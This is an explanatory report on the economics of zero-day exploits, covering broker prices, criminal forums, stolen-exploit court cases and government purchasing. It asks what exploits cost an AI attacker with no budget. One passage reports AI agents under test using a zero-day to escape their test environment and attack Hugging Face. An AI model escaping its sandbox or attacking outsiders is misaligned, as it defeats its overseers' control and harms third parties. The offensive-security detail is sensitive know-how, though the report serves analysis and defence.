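# The Market for Zero-Day Exploits and What Software Flaws Cost an Adversary Without Money

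## Software flaws, exploits and an adversary without a budget

The market for zero-day exploits is the trade in secret software flaws and the tools that use them. The sellers are security researchers and specialist firms. Some buyers want to repair the flaw and others want to use it. A single working tool can cost several million dollars. The trade exists because nearly all large programs contain mistakes, and a few of them let an outsider break in.

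Software makers have long treated the high price of exploits as protection. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, writes in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that it never thought it could eliminate exploits. It aimed to make them so expensive that only attackers with "functionally unlimited budgets" could afford them, and so valuable that even those attackers would hesitate to waste one. This strategy depends on attackers having to pay. AI systems can now find flaws and build exploits themselves, and an AI system acting on its own behalf might have no money at all.

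### From a coding error to working access

In an invented example, a company sells Parcel, a program that hospitals use to exchange documents with their suppliers. One of its programmers assumes that no document title will exceed 200 characters and writes no check for longer ones, so a longer title overwrites a neighbouring part of the computer's memory. This mistake is a *vulnerability*, or flaw, which is a defect that someone can use to make software do something its owner did not allow.

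Years later a researcher notices that overlong titles make Parcel crash. The file that causes the crash is a *proof of concept*. It shows that the flaw is real and that the researcher can trigger it at will, but crashing the program doesn't give anyone access to hospital records. After some weeks of work, the researcher has a file that makes Parcel carry out hidden instructions instead of crashing. This file is an *exploit*, a working tool that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Heelan (2026) describes an exploit as a capability to do something you should not be able to do. You can therefore test an exploit by running it and seeing whether you can do that thing.

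Parcel runs inside a sandbox, a confined area meant to limit the damage a compromised program can do, so the hidden instructions still cannot reach the patient records. A flaw in the operating system offers a way out. With an exploit for each flaw, the researcher has an *exploit chain*, several exploits combined to take full control of a device or system. Attacks on phones often need longer chains. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's annual review of such attacks, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) report that several chains discovered in 2025 contained three or more vulnerabilities. A chain that works without the victim opening or tapping anything is a *zero-click* attack.

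The makers of Parcel and of the operating system do not yet know about the flaws, so both are *zero-days*, vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet patched. People also call an exploit of such a flaw a zero-day. Then someone reports the Parcel flaw, and the company writes and publishes a *patch*, a correction to the code. The flaw is now an *n-day*, a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a patch that many users have not installed. A hospital that installs the patch forty days after publication has a *patch gap* of forty days.

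Those forty days can be more dangerous than the years before them, because attackers can use a patch as a guide to the flaw it repairs (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. Large organisations often have patch gaps much longer than that. *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), cites a finding that a patch for client software can take more than six months to reach 90% of an enterprise's machines. Even for Firefox, which updates itself, the patches that Xiao and colleagues studied appeared in the public source code a median of 19 days before the release containing them. According to an October 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, turned Firefox fixes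 from that interval into working exploits for six releases.

Counts of zero-days depend heavily on how the term is defined. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it for flaws unknown to a program's maintainers, and says that Claude found more than 500 of them in well-tested open-source software. Charrier and colleagues include only flaws that somebody maliciously exploited before a patch was public, and they counted 90 worldwide in 2025. Because the first figure counts flaws found by searching and the second counts flaws that investigators caught attackers using, neither can be used to calculate a share of the other.

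### Why "a bug" has no single price

Much confusion about prices comes from using one word for several products. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) arrange these products in a series of levels in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a paper on the economics of finding and fixing flaws.

The lowest level is the *candidate report*, in which an AI model or another automated system flags a possible security defect. For Parcel, that would be a scanner flagging the missing length check. The report becomes an *accepted vulnerability* when the company's own security team confirms that the defect is real. It becomes an *exploitable vulnerability* when a specified kind of attacker, such as a supplier with an ordinary account, also has a credible path of attack. The highest level is the exploit chain, which has to deliver access reliably on the versions that hospitals run, preferably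 without setting off an alarm.

Most candidate flaws never become working exploits. In early 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code, and the company submitted 112 reports to Mozilla. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that Mozilla accepted 22 of them, or 19.6%, and rated 14 as high severity. Mozilla therefore had to read about five reports for each real vulnerability. Several hundred attempts to build exploits produced two crude ones, which worked only in a test environment with security features removed. Firefox's remaining layers of defence would have stopped both.

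AI models have since become better at the harder stages of exploitation. Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, 18 Firefox patches and asked it to work back to the flaws. It produced crashes for 14 and working exploits for eight, although it was attacking Firefox's JavaScript engine alone rather than the whole browser. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it produced 18 crashes and eight full exploit chains that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The other ten Windows crashes did not lead to a full chain. Each attempt began with a published fix, so the results concern n-days.

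Pesoli and colleagues write the price of any one of these products as P = f(U, S, X, R, A), where U is its usefulness to the buyer, S its scarcity, X its exclusivity and the operational constraints it meets, R the legal and disclosure risk, and A the availability of substitutes. The formula has no estimated coefficients, so it cannot produce a dollar figure. It helps explain why the missing length check in Parcel can be worth almost nothing as an unconfirmed scanner warning, a modest reward as a confirmed report, and a great deal as one link in an exclusive chain. In 2024, the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, a price for exclusive, working capability.

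*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) adds access to the target's data, messages or session as one more product above the chain. A customer who pays for the contents of a mailbox has little reason to care whether the seller got in with a zero-day, an old flaw or a stolen password, so the cheapest route limits the price of the others.

An exploit's value also depends on how long the flaw stays secret. Guo, Hata and Babar (2020), in *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits*, model a sale in which "offenders" want to use an exploit and "defenders" want to fix the flaw. An offender gains value from the day it receives the exploit until the fix, and a defender gains value from the fix until the end of the software's life. Suppose an intelligence agency values the Parcel exploit at $10,000 a day. If the flaw stays secret for 100 days, the exploit is worth $1 million to the agency. If the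 company learns of the flaw on day ten, the exploit is worth $100,000. The seller can sell the same information to several offenders, but only until a defender obtains it.

The model also captures a problem with inspecting an exploit before sale. A buyer has to inspect it to tell whether it is new, but can then keep the knowledge without paying. Guo and colleagues assume that the exploit becomes worthless as soon as one defender has it, which is too simple because patch gaps of weeks or months often leave it with some value as an n-day.

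### Who buys

Software makers buy flaws to fix them, usually through a *bug bounty*, a payment to someone who reports a flaw. Google's programme paid more than $17 million in 2025, according to figures Pesoli and colleagues cite. *Exploit brokers* buy from researchers and resell, mostly to governments. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* describes Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, as a high-end broker with institutional clients.

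Governments build some of the exploits they use for espionage and police work and buy others. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, leaked files showed that the CIA had bought four of the fourteen exploits it was using against Apple's iOS. *Commercial spyware vendors* sell governments a finished surveillance service built on exploits, so one costly chain of exploits can serve many customers. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of the zero-days of 2025 to these vendors than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began counting.

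Criminals also buy exploits, at the cheaper end of the market. Trend Micro, a security company, found them advertising and requesting n-day and zero-day exploits on underground forums. Charrier and colleagues link nine of the 90 zero-days of 2025 to groups that were probably or certainly after money.

### Price, production cost and budget

The price of an exploit, the cost of producing it, and the budget of the attacker who uses it are easy to confuse.

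An exploit's price, which is what a buyer pays, can differ greatly from its production cost, which is what somebody spends to make it. If the researcher in the example puts $40,000 of labour into the Parcel exploit and the company patches the flaw just before the sale, the cost is still $40,000, but the price may be close to zero. A lucky find made in a single afternoon could sell for far more than it cost. Advertised prices in the millions are therefore poor evidence of what an exploit costs to make.

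Production cost also includes failures. Pesoli and colleagues give the cost of a confirmed finding as

(cost of generating candidates + cost of validating them) ÷ (number of candidates × share confirmed).

They apply the formula to the 112 Firefox reports. If an expert who costs $100 to $250 an hour needs between half an hour and two hours for each report, validation costs between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 accepted vulnerabilities. The hours and wages are assumed, not measured at Mozilla, but they show that checking can cost as much as searching. An attacker has to keep spending after the exploit works, because each update to the target can break it. Ellis estimates that on well-defended targets, maintenance costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months of an exploit chain going into use.

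An attacker's budget has to cover the whole operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, sorts attackers into five levels, each with an upper limit on spending per operation.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
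| Opportunistic professional | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state group, standard operation | 100 people in varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
| Most capable states, top priority | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion |

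On this scale, a $5 million iPhone exploit costs five times what a crime syndicate can spend on an entire operation and half of what a leading state group can. The comparison somewhat overstates the burden on states. The most capable of them can run more than 100 standard operations a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and can spread the price of one exploit over many targets for as long as nobody detects it. A syndicate pursuing one victim has to bear the full price in a single operation. Both also need time and resources to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, as Xiao and colleagues note.

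### An attacker with no money

An *unfunded adversary* is an attacker that starts with no budget, payroll or sponsor. A penniless human hacker is one example, and ranks low on the RAND scale because money, staff, time and skill all rise together on it. But an AI system might have no more money than an amateur and still have the skill and working hours of a large professional team.

The most important case here is the *rogue agent*, an AI system that acts for its own ends, outside the control of its developer or any operator. Some elements of this have already appeared. Lbath and colleagues find that by October 2025 AI agents were discovering and validating real vulnerabilities without human intervention, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were doing so within months. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* (2026) reports the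 first attacker the company has identified using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI developed, though the attacker directed the AI. Lbath and colleagues also describe a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a zero-day to escape their test environment, then attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets. The agents did not buy the zero-day from a broker, but they ran at OpenAI's expense because they began as part of its testing.

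An AI that finds its own software flaws would not need to buy exploits, but producing them would still take resources, mostly computing time, which somebody has to supply. How much it would save also depends on how much human attackers spend on zero-days, and Pesoli and colleagues stress that many attackers choose cheaper ways to break in.

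## What exploit brokers pay

Most published figures for zero-days come from brokers' price lists. A broker publishes a list to attract researchers and puts "up to" in front of its highest numbers, so the list shows the most that one buyer claims it would pay for an ideal product. Evidence of actual sales is much scarcer. It comes from criminal cases, leaked emails and occasional disclosures by officials, and most of it concerns single tools priced between about $40,000 and $2 million.

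### Advertised prices since 2012

The journalist Andy Greenberg published an early and much-copied price list in *Forbes* in March 2012, based on conversations with people in the trade. An exploit for Adobe Reader fetched $5,000 to $30,000 and one for Windows $60,000 to $120,000. Apple's iOS was the most expensive target, at $100,000 to $250,000. Each price was for the exclusive sale of an exploit that worked on the newest version of the software.

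Zerodium, which Chaouki Bekrar founded in 2015, advertised by publishing its prices. According to *The zero-day market*, ForkLog's 2026 overview of the trade, Zerodium was the first firm to deal this openly, and it resold its purchases mainly to intelligence and police agencies in NATO countries. Its competitors later published their own price lists. The table gives the highest advertised prices for exploits that take over a phone.

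| Date | Buyer | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Various, as compiled by *Forbes* | $100,000–250,000 | $30,000–60,000 |
| 2015 | Zerodium | Up to $500,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| 2019 | Zerodium | Up to $2 million | Up to $2.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | Up to $3 million | Up to $3 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | Up to $20 million | Up to $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | Up to $5 million |

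Between the *Forbes* list and Crowdfense's 2024 list, the top iPhone price rose 28-fold, or about 32% a year. General inflation explains very little of the rise, but the product also changed. The *Forbes* entry was for an iOS exploit of unspecified type, while Crowdfense's top price is for a complete zero-click chain.

Prices have also fallen. In September 2019, when Zerodium first offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits, it cut its offer for one-click iPhone chains from $1.5 million to $1 million. Bekrar explained that researchers were offering too many iPhone exploits. In May 2020 the company announced that it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploits for some months, for the same reason.

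Operation Zero, a Russian broker, made the largest offer on record. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), by the journalist Kim Zetter, reports that the firm raised its payouts for some phone exploits from $200,000 to as much as $20 million on 26 September 2023. The firm also specified that the end user was a country outside NATO, according to the report. SecurityWeek compared the offer with the $2.5 million and $3 million that Zerodium and Crowdfense were advertising. Operation Zero's head, Sergey Zelenyuk, replied that both firms were probably paying more already and had not updated their price lists. He had an interest in saying so, because it made his own offer look less unusual. But Crowdfense's prices did date from 2019, and the company more than doubled its top figure when it revised them in 2024.

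In that revision, Crowdfense advertised a $30 million budget for the whole programme and up to $9 million for a zero-click chain delivered by text message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The budget would have paid for three such chains, or for four iPhone chains at $7 million each. Pesoli and colleagues cite Crowdfense offers of $3 million to $5 million for WhatsApp and iMessage exploits, while Red Hot Cyber, an Italian security news site, reported offers of up to $8 million.

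Brokers also set prices for exploits in messaging apps. In March 2025, Operation Zero offered up to $500,000 for a Telegram exploit that required one click, up to $1.5 million for one that required none, and up to $4 million for a full chain that started in Telegram and gave the attacker control of the phone.

### Who is still buying

Of the brokers that publish price lists, Crowdfense is the most clearly still in business. According to ForkLog, it was still offering up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android exploits in spring 2026, so its top prices had not changed in two years. No large broker has published a newer list since. Zerodium has declined because its maximum of about $2.5 million stopped attracting sellers once Crowdfense was paying more, and because faster updates by Apple and Google shortened the time that the exploits it bought kept working.

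MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that the US Treasury sanctioned Zelenyuk, his company and five associated people and firms in February 2026. The sanctions freeze assets within American reach and forbid Americans to deal with the firm, but they do not prevent a company in St Petersburg from buying exploits with cryptocurrency and selling them to Russian customers. There is no public evidence on whether Operation Zero has stopped. The same order covered Advance Security Solutions, a broker operating in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan that entered the market in 2025, offering up to $2 million for exploits of Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp.

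Genuine new buyers can be hard to tell from fake ones. IRIS C2, which describes itself as a seller of offensive cyber capabilities in McLean, Virginia, attracted more than 4,000 followers on X while advertising payouts in the millions. In July 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) identified the people running it as two convicted felons whose earlier ventures included fake intelligence companies. A researcher who sent them a working exploit for evaluation would have had little protection.

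Price lists also leave out a large part of the trade. Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits and sells them only to the United States and its close allies. Such firms negotiate each sale in private, and their prices become public only when something goes wrong.

### What raises a price

Mark Dowd co-founded Azimuth Security, one of the two Australian companies that became Trenchant, and has spent much of his career selling exploits to governments. In *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024), an interview on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, he explains that hardly any exploit a broker sees would earn Zerodium's $2.5 million price for Android, which is for the best imaginable case. "Android" includes phones by Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi and many others, and an exploit that works on one model may freeze another for five minutes. Buyers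 will therefore ask which models are vulnerable, whether the attacker can identify the model in advance, what the victim sees if the attempt fails, and what equipment is needed to deliver the exploit.

An exploit's value depends partly on who is buying. Dowd considers a flaw in iMessage far more valuable than one in a phone's baseband, the chip that handles the radio signal, though researchers admire baseband flaws because they lie so deep in the device. An attacker can reach iMessage from anywhere with little more than the target's Apple ID, whereas a baseband attack needs a rogue base station nearby or the help of the mobile network. A government that controls its country's networks might not mind that requirement, and could pay well for a baseband exploit that is useless to a foreign intelligence service.

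Brokers pay much more for zero-click attacks, which need no action by the victim. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which reproduces Crowdfense's price list as of early 2026, gives $2.5 million to $3.5 million for a chain that begins when the victim opens a page in Safari. The zero-click iPhone chain costs twice as much. Operation Zero's price for a zero-click Telegram exploit was three times its price for one that needed a click. When an attack needs a click, the victim can ignore the link or forward it to someone who investigates such attacks. Dowd says zero-click exploits are also harder to write, because a messaging app usually doesn't give the attacker a programmable environment to work in, as a web browser does.

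*Persistence*, the ability to keep control of a device after it restarts, adds a smaller amount to the price. In 2019 Zerodium paid up to $2 million for an iPhone exploit chain with persistence and up to $1.5 million for a zero-click iMessage exploit without it.

Much of the labour goes into making exploits reliable. Dowd says the exploits that researchers publish often work only on the two phones on the author's desk. He says it takes a great deal of engineering to turn an exploit that succeeds perhaps 70% of the time into one that succeeds more than 95% of the time on many different models. Against twenty targets, the first would fail about six times and the second about once, and each failure might cause a crash that exposes the operation.

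Dowd's example of an overvalued flaw is Stagefright, a group of vulnerabilities in Android's media software that became famous in 2015. Stagefright affected the vast majority of Android phones, and commentators assumed it must be worth millions. But leading public researchers never produced a stealthy and dependable attack by text message. Dowd recalls that one version sent about 2,000 messages and then worked on some phones. Even a good version would have needed another exploit to take full control of the phone.

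Stronger defences raise the price of the exploits that still work. Apple and Google have added layers that confine an attacker who has already broken into one program, so a chain that once had three parts may now need five. If one essential part is missing, the others are useless. If each part has a 70% chance of surviving a year of software updates, a chain of three has a 34% chance of still working at the end of the year, and a chain of five has a 17% chance. Around 2018 Dowd began predicting that full chains would cost more than $10 million and that far fewer organisations would have one. He also expected buyers to settle for less. An agency that wants certain messages may be satisfied with an exploit that copies one file, without the expensive steps needed to control the whole phone.

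Prices also depend on how many people use the software. Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a full chain against Chrome on a desktop computer and $300,000 for one against Firefox. Chrome has many times more users, so an exploit for it will reach more of the people a government wants to watch, and the price difference therefore doesn't measure how secure the two browsers are.

### Why a firewall costs less than a phone

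An *edge device* is a router, firewall or remote-access gateway that stands between an organisation's network and the internet. Breaking into one can expose everything behind it, yet exploits for these devices are among the cheapest on the list that TrendAI reproduces. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit that takes over a Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix or SonicWall device from the internet, $75,000 for Juniper, and $50,000 for the home and small-office routers of D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear. A top iPhone chain costs 50 to 70 times as much as a Cisco exploit. Exploits for server software fall in between, at $250,000 for Microsoft Exchange and $500,000 for the Apache web server.

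The pricing relation of Pesoli and colleagues, P = f(U, S, X, R, A), helps separate the possible reasons. The table applies the relation's five terms to two products on Crowdfense's list.

| Term | Zero-click iPhone chain ($5–7 million) | Remote exploit for a Cisco or Fortinet device ($100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to the buyer (U) | Messages, location and microphone of one chosen person | A way into an organisation, repeatable against many others |
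| Scarcity (S) | Several rare exploits that must all work together | Often a single flaw, in a device with fewer layers of defence |
| Exclusivity and operational constraints (X) | Must stay secret and leave no sign on a phone its owner carries all day | Secrecy matters less where owners are slow to install patches |
| Legal and disclosure risk (R) | Sale to a foreign government may break export, secrecy or sanctions law | The same |
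| Available substitutes (A) | Few ways to read a distant phone unnoticed | Older flaws, stolen passwords, another maker's device |

The price gap must come mainly from scarcity and substitutes, because legal risk is much the same for both exploits and the firewall exploit may well be more useful to an espionage agency than the phone chain. TrendAI points to campaigns in which attackers used one edge-device exploit against hundreds of victims. Crowdfense lists twelve makers of routers and firewalls with published prices and several more without, and an attacker who cannot get into an organisation through one product can look for another. An attacker targeting a person who carries an iPhone has far fewer alternatives.

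Attackers also have less reason to pay for a secret flaw if they can get in through one that has already been patched. TrendAI describes such a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access gateway. Ivanti patched it on 11 February 2025, and a state-linked espionage group began exploiting it in mid-March.

TrendAI concludes that edge-device exploits are "significantly underpriced" for the access they give. That is true if price should follow usefulness, but prices don't work that way for other goods either. A buyer with five cheap ways into a network won't pay the full value of the network for any one of them. The low prices still suit a state with many targets and a limited budget, because it can afford to lose a $100,000 exploit and buy another.

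TrendAI supports its argument with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by its own Zero Day Initiative, which reports the winning flaws to the software makers. For phones, Crowdfense pays 20 to 40 times the prize money. For small-office routers, TrendAI estimates that the multiple is only two to five. That range is too narrow, since prizes of $3,000 to $25,000 and a broker's price of $50,000 give multiples from two to nearly 17. The gap between phones and routers is still wide for the larger router prizes, which presumably go to the better exploits. The premium over the prize money is roughly what a buyer adds to keep a flaw secret and receive a ready-to-use exploit, and it is usually small for routers.

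The same pattern appears in China, although the evidence is old. Nvwa, a Chinese broker, published a price list in which edge-device exploits were much cheaper than exploits for phones and computers. In April 2020 it was advertising a wider range of targets and "very generous" bonuses. Its website has since gone offline, and TrendAI says most such programmes disappeared from public view because of changes in Chinese regulation. The prices Chinese buyers pay now are unknown.

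### Contracts and actual payments

The best-documented sales of recent years involved stolen exploits. Peter Williams, an Australian who became general manager of Trenchant, stole at least eight exploit components from the company and sold them to Operation Zero between 2022 and 2025. He signed the contracts under a false name. In February 2026 an American court sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

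Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* reports from court papers that Williams's first contract, in April 2022, was for about $240,000, and that later ones were for $2 million in December 2023 and $500,000 in June 2025. All the contracts together came to a little over $4 million, which leaves an average of roughly $250,000 for each of the other five tools. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says he received $1.3 million. That is about a third of what he had been promised, and an average of about $160,000 per tool.

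That average is less than a hundredth of Operation Zero's $20 million offer, but the two aren't comparable. The offer was for a complete chain against a phone, while prosecutors describe the stolen goods as components and don't name the software they attacked. One of the contracts suggests that Operation Zero was willing to agree to a price it had advertised, at least at the $2 million level. Court papers note that the $2 million contract of December 2023 was consistent with a price the buyer had advertised publicly that September. No public record shows anybody receiving $20 million, or even $5 million, for a single exploit.

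The sale price was also far below what the tools were worth to their owner. Williams told the FBI that Trenchant lost about $35 million on two of the eight. Prosecutors asked for that amount in restitution, and Zero Day reports that the court set the amount at $10 million for the employer and its parent company, in addition to the $1.3 million he had already agreed to pay. A firm with several government customers can earn money from the same tool repeatedly, while a thief sells a copy once, to a buyer who knows the thief has few alternatives. Williams himself made less from the sales than from his legitimate job, which paid him more than $2.25 million over the same years.

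An older purchase shows how much a buyer's circumstances affect the price. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into the locked iPhone of one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Its director hinted that the tool cost more than he would earn in the rest of his term, which newspapers calculated to be at least $1.3 million. Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000, and in 2021 the *Washington Post* identified Dowd's old company, Azimuth, as the supplier. The tool required physical possession of the phone, so it was much less capable than the remote chains for which Zerodium was then advertising $500,000. The FBI paid more because it urgently needed to open one particular phone and because it was the final customer. Zerodium's figure was a wholesale price, before the broker added its margin.

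The emails of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, contain the fullest set of ordinary transactions. Unknown intruders published them in July 2015, and the researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich analysed the company's purchases soon afterwards. Hacking Team paid a Russian researcher, Vitaliy Toropov, $45,000 for non-exclusive rights to an Adobe Flash Player exploit. It paid the American broker Netragard $80,500 for exclusive rights to an Adobe Reader exploit. The Flash price was near the bottom of its range on the *Forbes* list, and the Reader price was almost three times the top of its range. Published figures can therefore be too low as well as too high, particularly when they are a few years old.

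### Terms of sale

Buyers and sellers cannot easily trust each other, both because of the inspection problem in Guo and colleagues' model and because even an honest seller cannot prove that no one else has a copy.

Operation Zero dealt with this by paying in stages. Under the contracts that Williams signed, the buyer made a first payment once it had confirmed that the code worked, and further payments only if the code kept working. The $500,000 contract of June 2025 provided for $300,000 at the start and two later instalments of $100,000 each. Zero Day describes another case in which he agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month, which could mean adapting the exploit whenever an update to the target broke it.

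Paying in instalments moves part of the risk to the seller. Suppose that before each of the two later instalments there is a 20% chance that the software's maker fixes the flaw and the seller cannot repair the exploit. The expected value of the $500,000 contract is then $300,000 + (0.8 × $100,000) + (0.64 × $100,000), or $444,000. Instalments also discourage the seller from secretly passing the exploit to a second customer, because that increases the chance that somebody notices it in use and the seller loses the remaining payments. Hacking Team also paid Toropov in instalments.

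The seller has much less hold over the buyer. Williams recognised that a South Korean broker had code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, and he later sold the Russians at least one more tool. American officials say that Operation Zero resold some of the stolen exploits to at least one unauthorised user. Researchers who sell to a broker and customers who pay for exclusive use both have to assume that the exploit may reach more people than the broker promised.

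Brokers can reduce the mistrust by acting as known intermediaries. In 2012 a broker known as the Grugq told Greenberg that he took a 15% commission for arranging sales to governments. Crowdfense (2018) introduced an online platform where researchers and other brokers could submit exploits under a standard process, and described it as an effort to modernise the market. The firm signs a confidentiality agreement with each seller, according to ForkLog, and says it follows export-control rules when choosing customers.

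It is less clear how carefully brokers check their sellers. Williams used the name John Taylor throughout, wrote from an email account he had opened for the purpose, and was paid in cryptocurrency. It isn't known whether Operation Zero ever learned his real name or where the tools came from. The broker could test the code, which may have been enough for its purposes. A firm that sells to Western agencies has stronger reasons to find out who wrote an exploit, because one that was stolen or already used by a rival intelligence service could embarrass its customers.

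### Prices on criminal forums

Criminals also trade exploits on closed internet forums, at different prices from those brokers pay. In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), Luca Allodi studied a leading Russian-language forum and found that exploits there cost about as much as legitimate bug-hunting programmes paid for flaws, or somewhat more. Both prices and the number of traders were rising. The exploits on offer changed more slowly than many security professionals assumed, because criminals kept using old ones that still worked. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* describes a similar trade a few years later, in which a zero-day typically cost more than $5,000 and lost most of its value as soon as a patch appeared. Sellers sometimes bundled several older exploits to make them more attractive.

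Kaspersky's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* counts only 547 offers to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024, about 26 a month. The buyers or sellers said half of these involved zero-days.

*Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports a newer count by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, which examined exploit advertisements from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers, the website software WordPress for 15%, and Fortinet devices for 7%. Exploits that run an attacker's code on a remote machine made up 34% of the offers, and another 27% only give more privileges to an attacker who already has access. In 44% of the offers, the target was a system reachable from the internet. Only a quarter of the sellers claimed that their exploit worked on current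 versions of the software.

Most of these exploits are simpler than the ones brokers want. Crowdfense offers $500,000 for an exploit of WordPress itself, which would give access to a large share of the world's websites. Nearly all the WordPress exploits that BI.ZONE found for sale were for plugins, which are optional additions by other developers that far fewer sites use. Only one seller claimed a flaw in the core program. Even Crowdfense pays no more than $100,000 for an exploit that extends an intruder's powers on Windows, which is a single link in a chain of exploits.

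Some of the forum sales in BI.ZONE's sample closed in less than six hours, which leaves little time for the testing that preceded Operation Zero's payments. A forum buyer is also unlikely to get months of support afterwards. Prices on criminal forums are lower partly because buyers take the risk that the product doesn't work. Antipov mentions no independent confirmation of the capabilities that sellers claimed in their advertisements.

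An advertisement from April 2026 shows why confirmation matters. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records a seller offering an exploit chain against recent iPhones that supposedly worked 95% of the time and exposed messages, photos and stored passwords. The price was $17,000 for exclusive rights, or $900 to $3,000 for non-exclusive rights. That spring, Crowdfense was advertising 300 to 400 times as much as the exclusive price for a zero-click iPhone chain. A seller whose exploit matched the description might accept a lower price to avoid a broker's questions, but is unlikely to accept a discount of more than 99%. The exploit was therefore probably much weaker than described, already widely shared, or invented.

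## What governments and spyware companies spend

Governments buy exploits and also employ people to find flaws, and China's government requires companies to report the flaws they discover. Spyware companies buy exploits, do their own research, and sell the resulting spyware to agencies that couldn't develop it themselves.

### The American purchasing budget

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for America's electronic espionage agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked a classified US intelligence budget. That year the NSA devoted $25.1 million to "additional covert purchases of software vulnerabilities". The sellers belonged to a growing grey market based largely in Europe, according to the Daily Herald's *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, a reprinted *Washington Post* story. MuckRock's *NSA contracts for exploits* recounts how a public-records request produced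 the agency's contracts with one seller, the French firm Vupen.

At the highest price on the 2012 *Forbes* list, $25.1 million would have bought 100 iPhone exploits, while at Crowdfense's 2024 prices it would buy three to five zero-click iPhone chains. The NSA probably wanted a different mix, because its engineers preferred breaking into networks to breaking into single computers. They kept ready-made tools for common makes of router, switch and firewall, which are among the cheaper targets on brokers' lists.

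The NSA's spending on these purchases was large compared with what defenders were paying. TrendAI puts the total payments of its Zero Day Initiative at tens of millions of dollars over two decades. The purchases were still minor next to the agency's other costs, equal to about 4% of the $651.7 million budget for its mission of breaking into foreign networks.

The NSA was limited more by staff than by exploits. Its break-in programme, code-named GENIE, left *implants*, hidden software that keeps a way in open, on tens of thousands of machines a year. In 2011 it had active implants on 68,975 machines, but its staff of 1,870 could make full use of only 8,448 of them, or 12%, because human operators had to control the machines remotely. The NSA designed an automated system, TURBINE, to manage potentially millions of implants. Even a free supply of exploits would have done little for the agency,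 because it already had eight times as many compromised machines as it could fully use.

The $25.1 million figure is now thirteen years old. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, an Atlantic Council study of how the United States and China obtain exploits, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) found that American agencies now face higher prices with stagnant budgets. Some agencies used to buy a company's whole catalogue to hide which exploit they wanted. DeSombre Bernsen thinks this practice is declining because it has become too expensive.

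### From the researcher to the agency

An agency usually pays much more for an exploit than the person who wrote it receives. A former official of the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that the final customer could pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. On those figures, intermediaries receive 87% to 90% of the final price, though they spend part of their share on testing and further engineering.

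Intermediaries can charge this much because sellers have trouble reaching the buyer. A seller needs an existing government contract or an acquaintance with the right official. Many contracts are classified and require staff with security clearances, which foreigners generally can't get. An exploit by a foreign researcher may therefore pass through several brokers and contractors before it reaches an American agency, which may not know who wrote it. The researcher also may not know how many governments have it.

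The agencies' caution adds to the cost. Some won't tell sellers which products they want to attack, so a seller can spend months on an exploit that nobody intends to buy. Others forbid the seller to share an exploit with any other customer, including other American agencies. Joint purchases are rare, and two parts of the same government may each pay for a way into the same product. Agencies may also send an exploit to an outside company for reliability tests. The software's maker may fix the flaw during the tests, and the testing company may be a competitor of the seller.

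The US government may also report a flaw it has bought to the software's maker. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies weigh whether to do this or keep the flaw for espionage and police work. An agency can get a waiver only by showing a pressing national security need.

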